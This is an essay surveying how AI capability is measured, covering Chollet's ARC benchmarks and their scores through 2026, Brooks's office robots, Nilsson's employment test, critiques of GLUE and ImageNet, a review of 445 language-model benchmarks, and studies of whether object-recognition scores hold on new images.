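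Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why the same score means less for the program than for the teenager. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess or solve analogy puzzles, so a person who does either well must be good at learning. A program may do well because its developers supplied the knowledge or an enormous amount of practice, and enough of either can produce any level of skill. Chollet concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks. He accepted ordinary task scores for systems that are only meant to do that task.

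He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out some weights and technical details, his measure is the average over a range of tasks of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what that practice covered. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent by this measure.

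The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Chollet therefore designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to roughly control for priors and experience. Its puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples.

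In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example shows three grey bars at the bottom of a black grid, two, five and three squares high. The output grid is the same except that the five-square bar is red. The rule might be to paint the tallest bar, the middle bar or any bar five squares high. In the second example, the bars are four, one and two squares high, and the first has turned red. Only painting the tallest bar fits both examples. In the test grid, four bars hang from the top edge. The solver has to realise that length still matters when the bars hang down, and then draw every square of the output grid correctly. In the next puzzle, the rule might be to complete a pattern hidden behind a patch, so knowing about bars won't help.

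### Scores on three versions of ARC

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has twice released a harder version. It announced ARC-AGI-2, which has harder grid puzzles, on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. According to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, human designers made hundreds of these games, which give players no instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to try actions, see what happens, work out what counts as winning and apply what they learn to harder levels. At launch, people scored 100 per cent and leading AI systems scored 0.26 per cent.

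| Version | Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's system | 43.0% | $40,000 |
| | December 2024 | Jeremy Berman's system | 53.6% | $2,900 |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | Under $10,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest | NVARC | 24.03% | |
| | 2026 contest | Fields Model | 91.25% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading AI systems | 0.26% | |
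| | July 2026 | Tycho (public games) | 100% | $2,986 |
| | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's AVO | 100% | |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| | By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | |
| | 2026 contest | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | 100% | |

The puzzle sets and computing limits varied, so small differences in score mean little. The two early community results are from a copy of the foundation's leaderboard, *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, and Tycho's is from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives NVARC's winning score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the final contest results, which the foundation released on 4 December. Four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, using programs that can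 run offline.

On ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

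ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. EconoTimes (2026) compared this with the same model's almost perfect score with the Provider Adapter. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it in a larger agent system called AVO.

The Decoder reports Chollet's view that a general AI shouldn't need hand-crafted help with a new task, since ordinary people don't. This objection would be strong against a harness that contained hints about the games, but it is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which mainly helps a model remember its own earlier work, something human players do unaided.

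### Did wider ability come with the scores?

The best evidence that scores on a toy task can rise along with broader abilities comes from ARC-AGI-1. Language models that answered without extended reasoning did poorly on it, and training them on more text helped little. Scores rose sharply with reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder describes ARC-AGI-1 as probably the first benchmark to pinpoint this breakthrough. Reasoning models were also much better at mathematics and programming.

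The contest scores are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize describes the entries as purpose-built for the competition, and *ARC Prize 2025* says NVARC relied heavily on synthetic training data. This is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill. The rise from 24 to 91 per cent in a year shows that people learned to build much better puzzle-solvers, but a purpose-built solver may be able to do little else.

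A model can also have wider ability and still score poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI was puzzled when it initially scored low on games that people could work out without instructions. Its score later rose, which suggests that the first score had partly measured how well the model could play with a poor memory.

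GPT-6 Astra tests the connection better than the contest entries do, because OpenAI built it for general use. But EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for it on GDPval, a test based on professional work, so its success at the games did not show how well it would do such work.

### What a toy task can establish

A toy task can reveal a missing ability. For example, if a simulated tower falls and only the plan can be at fault, the missing ability is planning. But researchers need to check that they have supplied everything else the task requires, and the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how easily they can overlook something as basic as memory.

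Toy tasks also help researchers isolate a cause, because they can change one thing and keep the rest the same. GPT-6 Astra's two scores are good evidence that the harness matters, but weaker evidence about which part matters, because the Provider Adapter both preserves reasoning and condenses conversations. Researchers could find out by switching on one feature at a time.

Success on a toy task can't show that a system would cope with the complications the task leaves out, such as jam on a block or an inaccurate camera. It also can't show that the system would notice what matters in an unfamiliar place, because the designer has usually decided that already. Winograd's list of facts included colours and which objects supported others, so SHRDLU never had to work out which features of a room were worth recording. ARC-AGI-3 removes some of this help by making players discover the goal, but its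 designers still chose everything that appears on the screen.

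## The case for testing in real conditions

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, thought that working out what to notice was the hard part of intelligence. He believed that researchers who did this work for their programs left the programs only the easy part.

### Brooks's robots

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) mentioned a classic planning problem in which a monkey has to work out how to reach some bananas. Programs received the scene as facts about boxes, bananas and what was above what, so a person had already left out everything irrelevant. Brooks concluded that the right description of a scene depends on the task, since a program checking whether the bananas were rotten would need quite different facts. He expected a mismatch between such descriptions and what real sensors deliver, although AI researchers tended to assume that their colleagues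 in machine vision would one day supply the descriptions automatically.

Brooks denied that AI could leave out real-world complications and add them later, as Minsky and Papert's engineer could with friction. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) summarised Brooks's view that AI's models are so false that relaxing their assumptions one by one will never bring them closer to reality. Dreyfus had reached a similar view through philosophy, but Brooks drew an engineering lesson, that researchers should build complete robots, however simple, and run them in ordinary surroundings from the start.

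Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot should therefore keep checking its surroundings instead of relying on a stored description. He built his robots' control systems in layers, each linking sensors to movement. The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, kept it away from obstacles. The second sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third steered it towards distant places. Allen's behaviour could be observed with only the first layer in place, whereas a planner or vision program has to be connected to the rest of a robot before it can act in the world.

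A later robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its laser-based can finder lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm, which began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert grasped it and drew back its arm as if it had found the can itself. Because no part of the system relied on a particular next step, Herbert could cope when the scene changed. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) reported that his robots worked without supervision in standard offices.

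Brooks also warned against "puzzlitis", the habit of proving that a system is general by having it solve the most obscure case anyone can think of. Solving very rare puzzles makes a system more complicated, and he thought the added complexity made it less reliable at everything else. He preferred to work on problems a robot would naturally encounter.

### How far could simple robots go?

Kirsh replied that insects can wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors, and that success at these tasks didn't prove the same approach would lead to higher abilities. He accepted that much activity needs little thought. Someone doing a jigsaw can often rely on looking closely, because the shapes of the pieces determine where they go. But people also prepare for events, take advice and draw analogies, and then the objects in front of them don't determine what they should do. Someone packing for a trip,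 for example, has to think about the weather in a place she can't see.

Kirsh thought such activities require concepts. A creature with the concept of red can notice what a red apple and red paint have in common, and consider whether something else might be red. One program from Brooks's group followed moving objects, including a bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug. It had no notion of an identifiable object, so it could hardly have obeyed an instruction to follow only the toys.

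Brooks answered that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that elephants are worth studying although they don't play chess. He also admitted that both camps relied on hope. Traditional researchers hoped that the sophisticated reasoning they had shown in very simple settings would work in complicated ones, while he hoped that methods that had produced simple behaviour in complicated settings would extend to harder tasks. This is a fair account of the disagreement, and it means that success at easy tasks in real conditions doesn't show that a method will work on hard ones. His evidence also had the same weakness as Winograd's dialogue with SHRDLU, because *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes what Herbert managed to do but not how often it failed.

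Brooks appealed to evolution to justify starting with movement and sensing. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago and humans only 2.5 million years ago, and people have been writing for about 5,000 years. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react. Language models count against this order of work, since they learned to converse and solve mathematical problems without a body. A defender of Brooks could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, but researchers evidently didn't have to build a good robot before building the models.

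Another reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that this required robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise. Brooks had treated "real" and "physical" as nearly the same thing. A program that tidies up a company's live customer records has no body, but it can still meet conditions nobody set up for it, and its mistakes matter.

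### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, thought researchers could take their tests from the work people already do. His proposal appeared in the same anniversary issue of *AI Magazine* as Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005). In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is then

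(jobs that machines can do acceptably) / (jobs that people do).

*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) took its examples from a US list of more than 1,500 jobs. They included computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. If the list had exactly 1,500 jobs and machines could do 300 of them acceptably, the score would be 20 per cent.

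Unlike Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test gives credit for partial success and doesn't reward pretence. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson cared whether a system could do the useful things people do, rather than whether it could fool anyone. The test also includes physical work. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which the Foresight Institute points out is already part of a housekeeper's job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranked the employment test as harder than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all those jobs.

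Nilsson's test also loses some of the strengths of Turing's. A judge in the imitation game can ask one machine about anything, but under Nilsson's test, 300 machines that each do a different job would earn the same 20 per cent as one machine that does all 300. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any job, and his test doesn't measure that. It is also slower than a conversation of a few minutes, since an employer may need months to find out whether a financial examiner is any good. Benchmarks based on paid work, such as GDPval, usually test separate assignments instead of whole jobs.

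Counting the jobs a machine can do may also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Davis, writing for the OECD, observed that a new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did before. Nilsson's list, for example, includes the job of dishwasher. A dishwashing machine can't do that whole job, which includes clearing plates and scrubbing pans, so it would add nothing to the score even though it has changed how kitchens work.

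### Can a dataset stand for everything?

Most researchers kept using datasets, some of which gained a reputation for measuring general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no dataset can do this. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

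GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is one of the two main cases that Raji and colleagues examine. Its builders collected about 30 ideas from colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks were all in English, and each required a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. Raji and colleagues objected that the builders had not based their choice on a theory of what understanding language involves. For example, the tasks did not explore how context changes what a speaker means. Doing well on them therefore doesn't necessarily show that a system understands language in general.

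ImageNet is their other case. Its categories came from an existing dictionary-like database and ranged from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". The objects tend to be in the middle of the photographs. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and only about 1 per cent from China.

Raji and colleagues' second argument is that people forget these limitations when they quote the scores. Once researchers treat a benchmark as the sign of progress in their field, they use its name to stand for the ability and leave out the details. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for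 sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat, a difference hidden by an average over several datasets.

Every measurement uses a finite sample, so the first argument can't rest only on GLUE being finite. A poll of 1,000 people can support a claim about 50 million if the pollsters choose them at random from a list of voters. GLUE couldn't be sampled this way because nobody has catalogued all the uses of language, and making the dataset larger wouldn't have solved the problem. Raji and colleagues recognised this when they wrote that the answer to the museum's problem is not to add more rooms.

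A poor measure of general ability can still help researchers find methods that work generally. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the rise of deep learning depended on ImageNet, and that GLUE provided the first effective demonstration of BERT, a breakthrough in language models. Their argument is therefore much stronger against what people conclude from scores than against using scores to compare methods. They accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, but for studying broader abilities they recommend other techniques, including detailed error analysis, audits for harm to particular groups, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

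### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers to see how common the problems with GLUE and ImageNet are among language model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts answered a fixed set of questions about what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its builders drew.

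| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or other property it was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that it measured this | 53.4% |
| Compared its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used only artificial tasks invented for the purpose | 28.5% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

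Nearly half of the definitions that benchmarks did give were contested, as with "harmlessness". About one benchmark in eight took its questions entirely from data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with AIME, a US mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

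They made eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark is meant to measure.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions back.
6. Use statistics when comparing models.
7. Study the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

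Bean and colleagues applied these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The problems require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well may lose marks for a slip in multiplication. They suggested letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the scoring software would work out. Models had also done significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

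The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of the papers it covered had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also examined what papers reported and didn't test whether the scores predicted anything. A benchmark whose builders never defined "reasoning" might still pick out the models that reason best. The counts are therefore good evidence that builders often fail to justify their claims, but weaker evidence that the claims are false.

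### Four different gaps

Critics often call a benchmark "unrealistic" without saying which of several faults they mean. Suppose a company wants to buy a robot like Herbert to clear drink cans from its offices, and asks the manufacturer for test results.

- **The test measures the wrong ability.** A program looks at photographs of desks and marks the cans. It gets 99 per cent right, and the manufacturer advertises a robot that clears desks. But finding a can is different from picking one up, and more photographs wouldn't help.
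- **The test covers too few cases.** Now an arm picks up real cans, but all of them are upright, undamaged and the same brand. A crushed can might defeat it. The testers need more kinds of can.
- **The test removes the surroundings.** The testers use hundreds of different cans, one at a time, on a bare laboratory table. A desk in an office also has cables and loose papers, and its owner may reach across at the wrong moment. The testers need to put these things back or go to an office.
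- **The test removes the need to decide what to do.** The robot works in a busy office, but an engineer points to each can and tells it when to start. Without her, it would have to work out whether someone is still drinking, whether a can is now a pencil holder, and whether to go into a room during a meeting.

The second and third gaps can overlap, since a desk with cables on it is also another case, but they are worth separating because a tester can spend years collecting cans without learning what happens when somebody bumps the table. Brooks wrote mainly about the third gap, and Raji and colleagues mainly about the first two. Herbert worked in real offices, but its designers had already decided that its purpose was to collect cans, so its success gave little evidence about the fourth gap.

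### Is a flawed measure better than none?

Benchmark builders can answer that a shared measure with faults is much better than none. Raji and colleagues themselves quote the builders of FERET, a US government face-recognition programme that began in 1993. Few earlier researchers had tested their programs on a common set of images, so there was "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms". Waiting for a perfect test could also delay work indefinitely, since the language researchers Samuel Bowman and George Dahl knew of no simple way to establish that a benchmark is a valid measure of ability.

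This is a good answer to the second gap when the purpose is to compare systems. If two robots face the same narrow range of cans, the better one will probably also be better with other cans, unless its designers built it around the test. Rankings on image benchmarks have often held when the dataset changed. The answer also works for the third gap if cables and passers-by hinder both robots about equally, but not if one of them depends on a clear table. In both cases, the company still can't tell from the ranking whether the better robot is good enough to buy.

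A common measure does not help with the first gap, because ranking robots by how well they recognise cans in photographs may reveal very little about their grip. An easier remedy is for test builders to describe the test accurately. GLUE would have attracted much less criticism if it had been presented as a collection of English sentence tasks. The fourth gap is harder to close. If an engineer gives every robot the same instructions, the results show almost nothing about which robot would have managed without her. Open-world evaluations, the subject of *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), are one attempt to provide that information.

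## Object recognition: do scores hold on new images?

Object recognition, the task of naming the things in a photograph, is the best-documented success of narrow benchmarks. Researchers in this field were also early to rebuild a famous test to see whether its scores would hold on new images.

### From PASCAL VOC to ImageNet

Early image collections were small and tidy. COIL-100 showed a hundred household objects against a black background. Caltech-101 used messier pictures from the internet, but most had a single object in the middle. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, describe each new collection as a reaction against the faults of earlier ones. PASCAL VOC, which began in 2005, was a reaction against lax testing, and the ImageNet contest copied its yearly format. In 2010, PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while the first ImageNet contest had 1,000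 categories and about 1.46 million images.

ImageNet had too many photographs for a small team to label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers searched for each category by name on image search engines, in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to read a category's definition and pick out the pictures that showed it. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers required more votes for difficult categories, such as Burmese cats, than for cats in general.

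The workers only confirmed that a suggested label fitted, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The contest allowed five guesses per picture so that a program would not be penalised for naming the apple. Top-5 error is the percentage of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Most later studies report top-1 accuracy instead, which counts only the program's best guess.

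| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting internal numbers (here 60 million) to fit examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto. Earlier winners had relied on visual features that people designed, such as ways of describing edges, while AlexNet learned its own from the pictures. Its error rate was almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and most teams switched to similar networks the following year. *Academic competitions* (2023) credits the contest with spurring and testing these methods, but not with inventing them.

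The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5 per cent, which ResNet beat in 2015. This doesn't mean ResNet saw better than people do, because the test also relied on memory. The categories included 120 breeds of dog, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, considered it unreasonable to expect even trained annotators to keep all 1,000 categories in mind. The organisers retired the contest's classification task after 2017.

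Researchers soon adapted these networks to harder jobs, such as finding every object in a scene and drawing a box around it. They now often train one large network on pictures and reuse it for many tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) left such a network unchanged, added a much smaller one, and slightly beat the best earlier systems at finding objects. The large network could also follow objects through a video without further training on video.

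### Guessing where a picture came from

In a game they called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections to identify which collection a new image came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing. When they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still picked the right collection out of five 61 per cent of the time. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

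Newer networks are better at identifying which collection an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7 per cent accuracy across three large modern collections, where random guessing would score 33 per cent. This shows that the collections differ, but not that a program trained to recognise objects in one would fail on the others. A program could notice that one collection has more sunny photographs and still recognise a car in the rain.

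Torralba and Efros ran a more direct experiment, training programs to recognise cars in one collection of pictures and testing them on that collection and on others. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses cars or raises false alarms. Across six collections, the score averaged 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they didn't. It fell from 96.9 to 26.7 for programs trained on Caltech-101, but only from 35.2 to 32.6 for those trained on PASCAL VOC.

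These drops reflect differences in difficulty between the collections as well as the unfamiliarity of the new images. A program trained to recognise people in ImageNet did better on average on the other collections than on ImageNet, because two of them were very easy. The programs also predated AlexNet and learned from only a few hundred pictures of each object. Still, the results gave researchers good reason to doubt that a high score on one collection would carry over to another.

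### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to change only the images. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, for images from a similar period. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before and chose ten images for each category. Then they ran existing models on the resulting 10,000 images.

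Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Its top-5 accuracy dropped from 96 to 90 per cent, which Recht and colleagues equated with losing about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models barely changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

To find the cause, they split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

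L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the model's measured error on the original test, and L_D is its true error on images from the same source. L_S′ and L_D′ are the corresponding errors for the rebuilt test.

- **L_S − L_D** is the effect of overusing the original test images.
- **L_D − L_D′** is the effect of distribution shift.
- **L_D′ − L_S′** is chance. With 10,000 images it is probably no more than about one point, which is far too small to explain the drop.

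The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If overuse were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning on the same images. Accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. A model that scored 70 per cent on the old test would be expected to score 57.5 on the new one, and a model that scored 80 to score 68.6, so a 10-point improvement on the old test corresponded to about 11 points on the new one.

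This is strong evidence that developers had made real progress, though it doesn't rule out overuse completely. If tuning had inflated every model's score equally, the pattern would look the same. To check this, researchers would need pictures collected along with the originals and kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

The researchers found that small choices about which pictures to include had large effects on scores. When they used the pictures that workers had accepted most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. Models scored 3 points lower with a less strict selection, and 12 points lower with the selection meant to match ImageNet. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three versions.

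Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a slight error in the matching. Suppose 70 per cent of all workers would accept a picture of a throne. If only ten vote, nine may happen to say yes, and the picture will seem clearer than it is. The new pictures from Flickr included many such borderline cases, while ImageNet's had already passed one round of selection. Matching pictures by their votes therefore made the new test harder than the old one.

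Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, who accepted the original images 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in scores remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from the rebuilders accidentally choosing less clear pictures, and scores would have fallen much less on new pictures that matched the originals.

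### Strange angles and backgrounds

ObjectNet's builders deliberately varied the camera angles, positions and backgrounds in their pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the dataset as about 50,000 photographs of objects in 313 categories. ImageNet shares 113 of those categories. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Barbu and colleagues found that leading models scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids developers to tune models on it, and anyone who posts one of its pictures online must keep the picture's thin red border, which makes copies easier to spot.

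In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that this comparison confused two tasks. Many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, so a program may name a different object rather than misidentify the intended one. He argued that researchers should give the program only the part of the picture that contains the intended object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that scores were substantially better when he did this.

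Which score matters depends on the use. The cropped version better measures how well a model recognises an object that somebody has already found. An app that has to identify a teapot on a crowded table must find the teapot itself, so the original drop is more informative for its developers.

### Shortcuts

One reason for such drops is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that usually appears with an object but isn't part of it. In an example from Torralba and Efros, if nearly all the boats in the training pictures are on water, a model can score well by detecting water. It will then miss a boat on a trailer and may report boats on empty lakes. Torralba and Efros suggested including many pictures of water without boats.

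*The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* describes earlier experiments in which networks could often name an object after researchers had removed it from the picture. In *PeRFception* (2022), researchers mapped which parts of a picture most affected a classifier's answer, and found that for many outdoor scenes it was the background. After they trained the classifier on pictures with altered backgrounds, its answers depended more on the object. Accuracy rose when they altered the background half the time, but not when they altered it every time.

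Backgrounds contain useful information, since a blurry shape on a desk is more likely to be a computer mouse than a live mouse. Relying on this shortcut becomes a problem only when an object appears against an unusual background. To see how much models depended on the background, Volkov and colleagues cropped each ImageNet picture to its largest object. EVA-02, a network trained with ImageNet's labels, lost 10.8 points, while Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that accepts text and pictures, lost 5.6. Cropping also changes how large the object appears, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the background.

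Camera angle and distance can also matter. *Objaverse* (2022) notes that few people would photograph a television while crouching behind it. It tested models on many digital objects, using 12 images of each from random angles. Accuracy on a typical view was far lower than the share of objects that a model recognised from at least one of the 12. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a model with 12 attempts may also get lucky. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) found that ImageNet-trained networks often failed when a person moved an object further away from a robot's camera.

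### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer networks do much better on these tests. The table gives top-1 accuracy from *DINOv3*, which compares networks already trained on other large collections. It adds a simple classifier to each network, trains the classifier on ImageNet and tests it on other datasets. PEcore comes from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

| Network | ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | ObjectNet |
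|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% |

The three best networks lost only 7 to 8 points on the rebuilt test and 9 to 11 on ObjectNet. The methods differ from those of 2019, so the improvement on ObjectNet is approximate, but it is too large to be explained by the change in methods alone. Developers now train on far larger and more varied collections of pictures, which is a likely reason for the improvement. If so, the networks improved partly because they had seen unusual angles in training, and they might still struggle with whatever their training pictures left out.

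ImageNet scores also predict ObjectNet scores less well than they predict scores on the rebuilt test. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are about 1 point apart on ImageNet and 2 on the rebuilt test, but nearly 13 on ObjectNet. Web-DINO scores lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet but higher on ObjectNet. The three leading networks still lead on every test, but small differences on ImageNet are a poor basis for choosing a system for unusual pictures.

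The differences that remain between leading networks on ImageNet are mostly small. In *MoE-ViE* (2026), five of them scored between 86.4 and 88.9 per cent, a sign of saturation. *Perception Encoder* points out that researchers usually test only the ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet, which rewards doing well on ImageNet's categories over recognising objects in general.

General-purpose models show a similar pattern on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and folded shapes, though these don't test object recognition. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests models on a standard set of puzzles and on a set that departs from it. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 92.6 per cent on the standard set to 80.6 on the other, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6 to 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3 to 48.7. The models ranked the same on both sets, and the best model lost the least. None of them had trained specially on the standard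 puzzles, so scores may have dropped because the other set was harder rather than less familiar.

### Wrong labels

A model can also be marked wrong for a correct answer, because some test labels are wrong. When ImageNet's organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand, they found only five wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues spent much longer on ImageNet's usual test set. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from AI models, boxed and named the objects that stood out. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent showed none from any category. One picture labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge, and another labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a very similar American snake. The researchers traced the snake photograph to a biologist in Utah.

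Part of the disagreement with the organisers probably arises because the new team rewrote many of the definitions. The annotators were also not wildlife experts, and the AI suggestions may have influenced them.

The corrections raised some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, while EVA-02 stayed at about 91. When a picture had one correct label and it differed from ImageNet's, GPT-5.4 gave the correct label 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent. This suggests that EVA-02 had partly learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. Some of GPT-5.4's gain may come from the more lenient scoring, which accepts any correct label when a picture shows several objects.

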